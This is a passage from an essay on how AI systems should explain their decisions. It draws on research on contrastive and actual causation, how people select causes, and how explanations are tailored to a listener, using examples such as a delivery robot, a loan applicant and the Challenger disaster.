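All five features are actual causes of the label "bee", because changing any one of them would stop the animal matching the bee row. Legs, eyes and compound eyes fail the fourth condition, since a fly has the same values. That leaves the wings and the stinger, so the explanation is that the program labelled the animal "bee" because it has four wings and a stinger, whereas a fly has two wings and no stinger.

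Changing only the wings would not have produced the answer "fly". No animal in the table has a stinger and two wings, so the program would have answered "unknown". *Contrastive Explanation* includes a proof that changing all the differences together does produce the foil. This matters to someone who wants to change a decision, not just understand it. A loan applicant who is told about only one of two differences may change it and still not get the loan.

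The third condition excludes impossible foils. If the user asks why the program did not output "octopus", there is no contrastive cause, because no input would make it produce that label. The right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

Miller's definition also covers comparisons between two versions of a system. Suppose a bank approved an application last year and refused an identical one this year, after retraining its program on new data. The inputs are the same, so the difference must lie in the equations that connect them to the decision. A method limited to the applicant's details could not find it.

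Miller concedes that he cannot show his definition is correct, only that it is consistent and has properties philosophers expect, such as those Hesslow proposed. The definition also assumes that the explainer already has the full causal model. This is reasonable for a table with five columns, but in a neural network, researchers first have to discover what the internal quantities represent.

### Why the whole chain is not an explanation

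Miller's complaint about research that stops at attribution applies even to a complete causal model. Denis Hilton drew the causal chain behind a story about a fatal car accident. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but the chain contained more than 20 events and 30 causes. The chain behind one decision by a large neural network includes billions of multiplications, far more than the person waiting for the parcel could sort through.

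The full chain of causes also doesn't pick out the difference she is asking about, just as the complete account of Lipton's smoking car didn't. People often don't need most of the chain. As Miller says, the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops.

### Mechanisms and goals

A knife is sharp because someone honed it, and also because it is for cutting. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call the first explanation mechanistic, since it cites parts and the processes that immediately produce something, and the second functional, since it cites functions or goals. This is close to Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?"

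A goal can explain an action even though it is reached only later, because something already present can cause the action. The robot turns into the long corridor before it delivers the parcel, so the delivery cannot have caused the turn. The cause could be an estimate of future reward, or a habit that training produced because it led to deliveries.

We can test whether a goal guides behaviour by blocking the usual route to it and seeing whether the system finds another. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, quotes William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings. A card stops the filings from reaching a magnet, but Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet. If someone closes the long corridor and the robot finds a third route that also avoids the crowd, that is evidence it was trying to avoid collisions. If it stops at the closed door, it may only have learned to turn left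 at that point.

Lombrozo tested whether thinking about goals changes what people count as a cause. In one story, Alice throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, but Carol steps on the cord, and the music plays. The music depended on both Alice and Carol, but only Alice's ball touched the button. Sixty-four people each read one version of this story or of a similar one about ordering office supplies, and rated how appropriate it was to call each person a cause.

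People rated Alice significantly higher than Carol when both acted by accident, but the ratings did not reliably differ when both acted on purpose. Lombrozo interprets this to mean that people who think in terms of goals mainly care whether the outcome depended on an action, while people who think in terms of mechanisms also care about the physical connection.

But Carol's wish for music might have made her more noticeable, whatever kind of explanation people had in mind. A second experiment, with 239 people, therefore included a version in which Alice and Carol both wanted the music but became so nervous that Alice lost hold of the ball and Carol stumbled onto the cord. Their wishes were the same, but explained their actions less well. On a six-point scale, the gap between the Alice and Carol roles grew from 0.35 points (4.94 against 4.59) to 0.86 points (4.74 against 3.88) in this version.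 This fits Lombrozo's account, although the effect came from the office-supplies story and was not reliable in the juggling one.

In a third experiment, Alice and Carol both threw balls at the button and Alice's arrived first, much as in the case of Suzy and Billy. People rated Alice 5.61 and Carol 2.28, in line with Halpern's definition.

Later researchers dispute the idea that people have two concepts of cause. *Revisiting Causal Pluralism* reports two larger experiments, with 400 and 450 people, in which acting on purpose raised the causal ratings of both the Alice and the Carol figures. People are also more willing to call the Carol figure a cause when she acts last. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne argue in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* that a single counterfactual concept of cause can explain this, because people find it easier to imagine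 recent events going differently. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with people's average ratings, though they had fitted the model to those same ratings. On either view, people care about what an outcome depended on, which is what a causal test of AI explanations needs to measure.

Whether an explanation cites a goal or a mechanism also affects what people infer from it. In *Explanation and inference*, Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) gave all their participants the same facts about how a property arose and what it was for. People who explained the property by its function were more likely to expect it in other things with the same function. Explaining it by its mechanism had a weaker effect on whether people expected it in things with the same mechanism. Someone who hears that the robot wanted to avoid collisions may therefore expect it to be careful around people everywhere. If it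 only learned to avoid crowds in corridors, that expectation will be wrong in a lobby.

### Three kinds of cause of an AI decision

"What caused the decision?" can be a question about the world, about the inside of the system or about its training. In Miller's imagined conversation, the arthropod program cites all three: the eight legs in the picture, the count it made of them, and the labels in its training set. The delivery robot's detour also has causes of each kind, and each calls for a different intervention:

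| Kind of cause | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An event in the world | People were standing in the short corridor | Clear the corridor |
| A quantity inside the system | The robot's estimate of future collisions was high | Overwrite the estimate and let the robot choose again |
| Something in its training | The reward function penalised collisions | Retrain the robot without the penalty |

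These causes usually form a chain, but the robot's internal estimate can cause a detour even when the corridor is not crowded. This happens if its camera registers reflections in a glass wall as a crowd. The explanation "the short corridor was crowded" would then be false, but "the robot predicted collisions there" would be true. An engineer looking for the fault needs to know which of the two causes an explanation describes.

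Causes in training are the hardest to test, because retraining a large system is expensive. Removing a single training example may also make no difference when thousands of similar ones would have taught the system the same thing. As with the lightning and the match, no single example was necessary, and the cause may be the whole group.

### Explanations that cite no cause

Some good explanations do not seem to be causal. Miller mentions explanations of what happened or what someone meant by a remark, but leaves them aside. These are easy to separate from causal explanations because they do not explain why an event occurred.

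Mathematical explanations are more difficult cases. Suppose a dispatcher asks why a program did not share 23 parcels equally among three robots. The answer is that 23 is not divisible by three, but nobody can change that fact to see what would happen.

One reply to this objection is to require causes only when the question is why a system made one possible decision rather than another. These are the questions people most need answered when they rely on an AI system. If the dispatcher asks why one robot got seven parcels rather than eight, both outcomes were possible and the arithmetic is the same for both, so the explanation has to cite something else that made the difference. If she asks why the parcels weren't divided equally, the foil was impossible, and the right answer is to say why. Miller's definition already treats impossible foils separately. A weaker reply is that the number of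 parcels is a cause, since the program could have shared 24 equally, but that explanation still relies on a fact about division that caused nothing.

### The causal test

An explanation passes the causal test if changing what it cites would change the decision. An explanation that cites the long corridor's blue carpet fails if the robot would still take that corridor with a grey carpet, unless changing the carpet triggered a backup cause.

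Backup causes make the test harder to apply. Suppose the short corridor was crowded and its door was also shut. Clearing the crowd would not change the robot's route, but that does not make the crowd irrelevant. The tester also has to try changing several things together, and holding other parts of the situation as they actually were.

Some systems, including many language models, choose partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. For these, the tester should run the system many times with and without the change and compare how often it makes each decision.

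The tester must also change what the explanation cites. If it cites the robot's internal estimate of collisions, overwriting that estimate alone is a more direct test than clearing the corridor. Clearing the corridor would probably lower the estimate, but it would also change many sensor readings, any of which might alter the route.

The causal test doesn't limit how long an explanation can be. A printout of every number in the robot's neural network would pass, since changing enough of those numbers would change the decision.

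## Selection: which few causes to mention

Denis Hilton's diagram of more than 20 events and 30 causes shows a story from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Jones drives through a yellow light on his way home and dies when a truck driven by a teenager who has taken drugs hits his car. Everything in the diagram contributed to the crash, so the causal test gives no way to choose between the items. Yet people who explain the accident mention only one or two.

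Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they were relatives of Mr Jones, who had died in a collision with a truck, and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". In one version he had taken an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. People more often changed the route in the first version and the departure time in the second. Miller notes that they did not simply undo the least probable event in the story. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to sympathise with the truck driver's family instead, they more often undid something the driver had done, so their point of view affected which of the same causes they chose.

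Hilton separates two reasons for leaving out a possible cause. People "discount" it when evidence for a rival cause makes them doubt that it played any part. They "background" it when they accept that it was a cause but think it has no bearing on the question. An AI system with an exact record of its own computation would not need to discount any causes, but it would still have to leave out almost all of them because they have no bearing on the question.

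### Difference, abnormality and intention

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals. It also would not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but nobody offers that as the explanation. Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people explain an event by the conditions they consider abnormal. Oxygen is present at every launch, whereas most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

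Here abnormality and contrast lead to the same answer because the foil is a normal launch. They would conflict if someone asked why Challenger exploded when another shuttle with faulty seals did not. The seals would be just as abnormal, but they would not explain the difference.

"Abnormal" can mean rare or contrary to a rule. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe an experiment about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so when the rules allow professors to take pens, even though professors take them just as often in both versions.

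Intention also affects which causes people select. Hilton and colleagues told people about an accident caused by ice on a road. The water had come from someone who sprayed the road deliberately, someone who left it there by accident, or a storm. People rated the deliberate act as the best explanation, the accidental one next, and the storm worst. People seem to trace causes back past a recent abnormal event, such as the ice, if they can reach something that a person meant to do.

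### Necessity, robustness and responsibility

In Lipton's view, people prefer explanations that cite necessary causes. Miller illustrates this with a beetle whose wings grow unusually long if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because the other would have the same effect. On Lipton's view, the temperature is therefore the better explanation, even for someone who knows which mutation the beetle has.

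People also prefer robust causes, which would still have produced the effect if other conditions had been somewhat different. If the delivery robot avoids the short corridor whenever it is crowded, whatever the time of day or the parcel, the crowd is a robust cause of its detour. A scratch on the camera that mattered only in this morning's light is not a robust cause, so the person waiting for the parcel can ignore it, although an engineer would want to know about it.

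Responsibility turns necessity into a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a cause this score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six would have been decisive, so N is 5 for each voter.

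| Result | Other votes that must change (N) | Responsibility of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

Causal responsibility in this sense differs from moral blame, which also depends on what someone knew. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

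Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the responsibility score with a game in which teams won or lost according to how accurately their members counted triangles in a picture. The score predicted how much responsibility players assigned to one another better than either a simple but-for test or a measure of how far off each player's count was.

However, responsibility cannot explain why people cite the faulty seals rather than the oxygen as the cause of the Challenger explosion. The explosion needed both, so N is 0 for each and both score 1.

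### Models that combine the criteria

Icard and colleagues combine necessity, sufficiency and normality in one formula. They suggest that when people judge whether C caused an outcome, they sometimes imagine that C did not happen and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. At other times they imagine that C happened and ask whether it would have been enough. The more normal C is, the more often they imagine it happening:

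strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) stands for how normal C is, in both senses of the word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of launches have faulty seals, oxygen is always present, and faulty seals and oxygen together always cause an explosion. An explosion requires both, so each has a necessity of 1. Faulty seals are always sufficient because oxygen is always present, so their strength is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1. Oxygen is sufficient only in the 1% of launches with faulty seals, so its strength is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

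When either of two causes would have been enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The formula then makes the strength of C equal to P(C), so it predicts, surprisingly, that people will prefer the more normal cause. Icard and colleagues tested this with short stories. In one, Suzy and Billy enter a room and set off a motion detector, which takes two people to trigger in one version and only one in the other. Suzy is supposed to be there, while Billy is either supposed to be there or forbidden to be. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment replaced forbidden actions with rare events. The analysis included 426 people in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

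| Type of abnormality | What the outcome required | Rating when the cause was abnormal | Rating when it was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Forbidden | Either cause | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Rare | Both causes | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Rare | Either cause | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal is hard to explain if people simply blame whoever broke a rule, since Billy's offence is the same whether the detector needs one person or two. It also means that a program that always named the most unusual cause would match people's choices when an outcome needed every cause, but not when any one cause would have been enough.

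Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose a different calculation in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. In their model, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone, favouring those that were likely and close to what happened. They then pick the cause whose presence correlates most strongly with the outcome across these possibilities.

To compare the two models, they designed a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten were. The player drew four coloured balls, one more than needed, so no single draw was necessary. Icard's formula therefore predicts that people will favour the likely draws. The 37 participants instead favoured the unlikely draws, as the correlation model predicts, rating them 6.45 out of 9 against 5.35 for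 the likely ones.

People do not always choose the rarest event, though. In a larger experiment, a player drew one ball from each of three urns and needed at least two coloured balls. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5%, 50% and 95%. When all three balls were coloured, people gave the 50% draw the highest rating. In about 90% of games, the 5% urn yields a black ball and the 95% urn a coloured one, so the 50% urn decides the result. But when the ball from the 95% urn was black, the player needed coloured balls from both other urns, and people rated the 5% draw highest.

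These results favour the correlation model but do not settle the question. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested the leading models and a new one on a more realistic situation with uncertain causes, and all of them fell short in some respect. Participants in the urn games also knew exactly how likely each event was. To choose causes this way, an AI system would need information about what its users regard as normal, which is often not in its data.

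### Simple and complex explanations

Another common claim is that people prefer simple explanations. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. She might have stopped exercising and caught both mononucleosis and a stomach virus, or she might be pregnant. People preferred to explain all three problems by pregnancy alone.

They may have preferred pregnancy as the explanation because it was more probable. If each condition affects one person in 100 and they are independent, pregnancy has a probability of one in 100 and the other three together have a probability of one in a million. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated simplicity from probability by asking people to diagnose patients whose symptoms could come from one disease or from two, and telling some participants how common each disease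 was. Participants who weren't told chose the single disease. Those who were told preferred it less strongly, but they generally accepted two diseases only when that was at least four times as likely. People who favoured the single disease also tended to remember it as more common than they had been told.

Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate probability when they lack clear information about it. This is often sensible. As Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) point out, someone who assumes that diseases are rare has reason to think a patient is more likely to have one disease than two. Relying on simplicity becomes a mistake when people have better information and give it too little weight.

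Researchers also disagree about what counts as simple. Early studies counted all the causes an explanation cites, a measure that *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* calls node simplicity. Later research counts only the causes the explanation leaves unexplained. For example, an explanation that cites a patient's stress, and the poor sleep and undereating that result from it, cites three causes but leaves only the stress unexplained.

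People sometimes prefer explanations with more causes. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. It was modest when one cause competed with two that jointly produced a single effect, and with another arrangement of causes people preferred the complex explanation. In an older study that Miller cites, people thought "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" was a more likely explanation of why he went to a restaurant than hunger alone. The longer explanation cannot be more likely, since Fred is hungry in every case where he is both hungry and has money, but it gives a fuller account of how he came to eat there.

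Most of these experiments asked people which of several possible explanations was true. Selection is a different problem, because the explainer already knows the causes and has to decide how many to mention. For example, a general preference for diagnosing one disease doesn't justify telling a patient who has two diseases about only one of them.

In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used a song recommender to study how much an explanation should mention. They varied how accurate the explanations were (soundness) and how many of the underlying causes the explanations covered (completeness). They then measured how well people understood the way the program chose songs (their mental models).

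Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best mental models. When one quality had to be reduced, keeping completeness helped more than keeping soundness, though people trusted the complete but unsound explanations less. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. These results count against the idea that one or two true causes are always enough, although only certain kinds of added information helped. They do not show that accuracy is unimportant, since a full but partly wrong account can give someone a good general picture of a program and still mislead them about a particular song.

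Kulesza and colleagues drew three principles from this work: be sound, be complete and don't overwhelm. The third conflicts with the first two, but a system can ease the conflict by how it presents the details. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could open up the details step by step took in much more than people who read summaries, and found it about as demanding. Showing all the details at once did not reliably lead to better critiques than showing a summary. Users found summaries more comfortable, although the summaries did not necessarily tell them enough.

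### The objection from bias

Miller writes that people select causes "in a biased manner". He means this as a description, but it is also a reason not to copy them. People who disagree about the morality of abortion or euthanasia also disagree about what the people involved caused. People also favour visible, built-in features over history, so they attribute their fear of spiders to the spiders' legs rather than to their own parents' fear. An AI system that chose causes in the same way would give answers that sounded natural and confirmed its users' prejudices.

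Selecting only abnormal causes can leave out what someone needs to know. Suppose a bank's program lowers the score of any applicant who lives in a poor district, and most applicants do. For an applicant from one of these districts, the address is normal, so a system that names only abnormal causes will cite her missed payment instead. Both lowered her score, but she will not learn that the program penalises people from poor districts.

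The risk grows if a system also gives up accuracy to gain trust, which Miller allows. He suggests that such a system could weigh simplicity, generality and agreement with prior beliefs at least as heavily as likelihood.

Much of what looks like bias in how people select causes has a purpose. Quillien and Lucas argue that people select causes that will lead to the same effect in other situations. Knowing about lightning helps more in predicting or preventing fires than knowing about oxygen, which is present in countless places where nothing burns. On this view, selection draws attention to causes people can use, and an explainer who lists every cause equally makes those harder to find.

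This is persuasive for abnormality and robustness but less so for moral disapproval or a preference for visible features. In an experiment by Joseph Williams and colleagues, people who explained why items belonged to a category learned the general pattern better than people who only thought aloud, but were worse at classifying exceptions. This drawback matters because exceptions are often where AI systems fail. Quillien and Lucas's experiments show that people choose causes roughly as the model predicts, but not that hearing those causes helps anyone predict what happens next.

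So a system has good reason to focus on the question and on useful differences, as people do, but it need not copy every preference psychologists have found. It should choose only from causes that pass the causal test. What it leaves out should also depend on who is asking, because an auditor checking the bank's program for discrimination needs to hear about the ordinary causes that the applicant didn't ask about.

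### Which criterion helps a machine to learn

A learning agent also has to select causes. When a reward arrives after hundreds of actions, the agent has to work out which of them deserve credit. The usual discount factor gives more credit to recent actions, whether or not they mattered. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) instead use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the record of what happened and identify the earlier events that best explain the outcome. A program then moves the reward back to those events without changing the total.

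In Crafter, a game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools, one episode ended with a reward of 4 points. The language model traced the reward to collecting wood, making a wooden sword and reaching stone. It traced these to earlier steps such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. When episodes could last 1,000 steps, agents trained with this method scored about twice as much as those trained with LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit.

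That result shows that selecting causes can help an agent learn, but not which criterion works best. To compare criteria, Corcoll and colleagues used records of people watching short videos. The language model saw what someone had watched and whether they later returned, and named up to five videos that had probably contributed. Its instructions came in six versions:

| Criterion | Instruction to the language model |
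|---|---|
| Neutral | Choose plausible contributors |
| Counterfactual | Choose events without which the outcome would be less expected |
| Hard to vary | Give an explanation that would weaken if its details changed |
| Breadth | Look for stable preferences that also explain other behaviour |
| Simplicity | Rely on few underlying preferences |
| Integrated | Combine breadth, simplicity and specific evidence |

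A smaller language model then learned to predict which videos people would like, with more weight on training examples that earned more credit. Compared with equal weighting, all six versions made the model better at distinguishing videos people engaged with from those they skipped. Breadth helped most, by 1.99 percentage points, but it made almost no difference when the model ranked a video the user liked against 99 others. LaRe changed those rankings most, and the counterfactual criterion also affected them.

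The success of breadth fits the idea that useful explanations cite causes that generalise, but it is weak evidence. Each version had only three training runs, and the test covered 300 people. The language model may not have chosen simple explanations even when instructed to prefer them. The learner was also a program trained on past records, so the comparison cannot show which criterion would help a person understand an AI system.

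The method also depended on the language model's prior knowledge. In a related experiment, the model received mostly anonymous codes instead of descriptions of the videos, and agents learned less well than those given an ordinary reward at every step. Choosing the right events seems to require some knowledge of what they are.

### The selection test

An explanation passes the selection test if it gives a few causes, chosen for their relevance to the question and not only for their size. A good way to apply the test is to include a large cause that does not help to answer the question. Suppose the delivery robot expects these points:

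| | Long corridor | Short corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +100 | +100 |
| Time | −8 | −5 |
| Collisions | −1 | −9 |
| Total | 91 | 86 |

The expected reward for delivery is by far the largest number, but it is the same for both corridors. If someone asks why the robot did not take the short one, "because it expected 100 points for the delivery" fails the test, as does a printout of every sensor reading. "Because it expected fewer collisions" passes. If they ask instead why the robot did not stay at the charging station, the answer should cite the delivery, because the robot would deliver nothing by staying there.

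A program that always lists its three most heavily weighted inputs is brief, but it fails the test because it gives the same list whatever the question. The test doesn't require a fixed number of causes. People usually expect one or two, but some methods for reward-based explanations look for the smallest set of reasons that accounts for the choice.

The number of causes to mention also depends on what the person wants to do with the answer. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to anyone with at least six of 11 warning signs, and an applicant has all 11. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each sign has a responsibility of 1/6. Fixing only the most unusual one would not get her the loan. A short, helpful answer would be that she has all 11 signs and needs to clear any six.

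## Conversation: fitting the answer to the person who asks

Telling the applicant that she has all 11 warning signs helps only if she doesn't already know it. If she has read the bank's list and counted for herself, she may want to hear why the bank treats a recent change of address as a warning sign. Both answers are true and concern causes of the refusal, so the choice between them depends on what she knows.

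Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, divides explaining into two stages. In the first, hypothesis generation, the explainer looks for the most likely account of the event. In the second, explanation tuning, the explainer uses that account to answer one person's question, aiming to close a gap in that person's knowledge.

Hilton's example is the Challenger disaster. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, and one of them burned through. "Because they launched in cold weather" is true, but it will confuse someone who doesn't know that the rocket had rubber seals or that cold stiffens rubber. Someone who knows all this needs to hear about the seals if they ask about the shuttle's design, and about the cold if they ask about the decision to launch.

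### Grice's maxims

For the second stage, Hilton borrows four rules of cooperative conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. The delivery robot could break each of them:

| Maxim | Rule | Answer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "The short corridor was closed", when it was open |
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more | A printout of every sensor reading |
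| Relation | Be relevant | "The long corridor has a blue carpet" |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Q(s, a₂) exceeded Q(s, a₁)" |

The maxims can conflict. Early in the search for Challenger's fault, the explanation "something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true but too vague to be useful. Each more precise account in the *New York Times* gave readers more information but was more likely to be wrong.

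Hilton's experiments suggest that people judge relevance separately from truth. In one story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that this was a routine factory test, they rated "because the hammer hit it" less informative, less relevant and worse as an explanation, but no less true. In another story, a man blames his lung cancer on the factory where he works, which has nine times the cancer rate of comparable industries. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they rated his explanation less true and less relevant.

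Irrelevant details also do harm. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller reviews, people predicted the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers told participants that the facts had been picked at random. People apparently assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters. If the robot mentions its battery level along with the crowd, the listener will probably conclude that the battery had something to do with the detour.

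### What the listener already knows

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, tested whether people adjust their explanations to the listener's knowledge. Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained to a listener, who was really one of the researchers, why George had done it. The researchers had told some participants that the listener knew about George, some that the listener knew about the circumstances, and some that the listener knew about neither.

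In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants tended to cite an unusual factor that they thought the listener didn't know about. A second experiment replicated this result and found that people explained the same event differently to listeners who knew different things. Some earlier work had predicted that "high self-monitors", people who adjust their behaviour a lot to suit their company, would do this more than others, but they did not, and if anything they did it less. This suggests that adjusting an answer to the listener's knowledge is an ordinary part of answering a question and doesn't depend on unusual social skill.

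*Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment on shared knowledge must keep the information constant and vary only whether both people have it. The George experiment seems to meet this standard, since all the explainers read the same report. But the researchers also told the explainers what their listeners knew, and people are less reliable when they have to keep track of this themselves. In eye-tracking experiments, listeners sometimes considered whether the speaker meant an object that the speaker could not see, and then had to correct themselves. An AI system would face the same difficulty, although it could ask its users what they know.

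### A definition that includes the listener

Halpern and Pearl give a formal version of the idea that an explanation must tell people something new. They represent the explainee's knowledge as the set of situations that he or she considers possible. Relative to that set, X = x explains a fact if it meets four conditions:

1. The fact is true in every situation in the set.
2. In every situation in the set where X = x is true, it causes the fact. Irrelevant additions are allowed at this point.
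3. X = x is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.
4. The explainee considers it possible that X = x is true and also possible that it is false.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the long corridor in two cases: when the short one is crowded and the parcel is fragile, or when it has a second delivery to make along the way. Today the short corridor is crowded, the parcel is fragile and there is no second delivery. Three people know this rule and see the robot take the long corridor:

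| Person | Already knows | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The parcel is fragile | The short corridor was crowded |
| Guard | The short corridor is crowded | The parcel is fragile |
| Dispatcher | Neither | The short corridor was crowded and the parcel is fragile |

The customer considers three situations possible: a crowd, a second delivery, or both. "The short corridor was crowded" meets all four conditions for her. In the situation with both, either one alone would have been enough, and the definition of cause that Halpern and Pearl use here counts each as a cause. "The parcel is fragile" fails the fourth condition because she ordered glassware, so she already knows this. For the guard, "The parcel is fragile" meets all four conditions, and "The short corridor was crowded" fails the fourth.

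The dispatcher needs both facts. If she hears only about the crowd, for all she knows the parcel was sturdy and the robot had a second delivery, in which case the crowd made no difference.

A fourth person might know about the crowd and the parcel but not the rule, and so needs to hear the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows the risk needs to be told what work he did.

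People often accept less than a full explanation. If Victoria comes home with a tan, they are usually satisfied with "she went to the Canary Islands", although it might have been cloudy there and she might have used a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call this a partial explanation. They define its goodness as the probability that it meets the conditions for a full explanation, given that it is true. If there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, its goodness is 0.9.

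The four conditions do not require an explanation to be true. "The robot had a second delivery" meets all of them for the customer, even though it is false. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can add truth as a further condition, and a system that explains its own decisions needs that condition. Without it, the system could give whichever possible cause the customer would find most agreeable.

### Explanations as useful messages

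In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard go further and define a good explanation by what it does for the listener. Their listener must choose between options whose payoffs depend on how the world works. The speaker picks the message that best balances the quality of the listener's decision against the effort of producing and understanding the message. The listener then considers why the speaker chose that message over others. The explanation is good to the extent that it raises the listener's expected payoff.

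Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In fact a fire needs both. Replacing his roof has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise.

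"Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" each rule out one of Bob's four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But after the first answer, Bob knows that keeping his roof has a payoff of −1. After the second, three possibilities remain, and the expected payoff is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −1/3. If people make fewer mistakes when the difference between their options is larger, the answer about thatch is more likely to get him to replace the roof.

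Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do with an answer. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in similar cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of houses are in drought areas and 20% have thatched roofs, independently of each other. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference in the 80% of cases with a drought, while ending the drought makes a difference in only the 20% with thatch. The speaker should cite the thatch, the rarer condition. If either alone is enough, the percentages are reversed and the speaker should cite the drought. Icard and colleagues found the same pattern with the motion detector, where people preferred the abnormal cause only when the outcome needed both causes.

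Under this account, a good explanation can also cite something the listener already knows, which Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition rules out. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason and wonders whether the birthday is too. Alice has time to mention only one thing, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob can infer that the birthday doesn't matter, since otherwise she would have mentioned it.

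People may draw the same kind of inference from what an AI system leaves out. If the loan applicant with both a low income and a recent default hears only about her income, she may conclude that the default didn't affect the decision. Bob's inference is sound because Alice knows the truth and wants to help him. The applicant has no such grounds if the program just prints the first cause it finds, but she may draw the inference anyway.

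Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows all the relevant causes and aims only to help. They admit that their examples are contrived, and they offer a mathematical model, not a new experiment. The model's main support is that the single aim of being useful is enough to derive several features that other theories have to stipulate, such as a preference for causes the listener doesn't know about.

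### Understanding without a listener

Hilton calls causal explanation "first and foremost a form of social interaction". One objection is that people also find explanations alone. A scientist may work out why an experiment failed without telling anyone. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks a theory of explanation should look past the way scientists communicate to the explanatory facts themselves, as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion only to see the stars more clearly.

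Harding and colleagues reply that looking for an explanation means trying to become able to answer a why-question from an imagined listener with similar goals. The scientist need not want to tell anyone the answer.

This reply works for knowledge that people can put into words. But a mechanic may recognise from an engine's sound why it is misfiring, and repair it, without being able to tell an apprentice how she knew. Harding and colleagues would have to say that she has a good causal model but lacks part of what an explanation requires. Someone who thinks she already has the explanation will see this as a decision about how to use the word "explanation".

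This dispute matters less than it seems. The causes of an event, such as the asbestos that caused Mr Johansson's cancer, are the same whoever asks, but which cause is worth mentioning depends on what the person asking already knows. This is true even of a scientist working alone, who is trying to fill a gap in her own knowledge. Explanation therefore needs a person with a question, but not always a second person to answer it. When an AI system explains a decision to a user, there are two parties anyway, and the system has to find out what the user doesn't know.

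### Questions, arguments and returns

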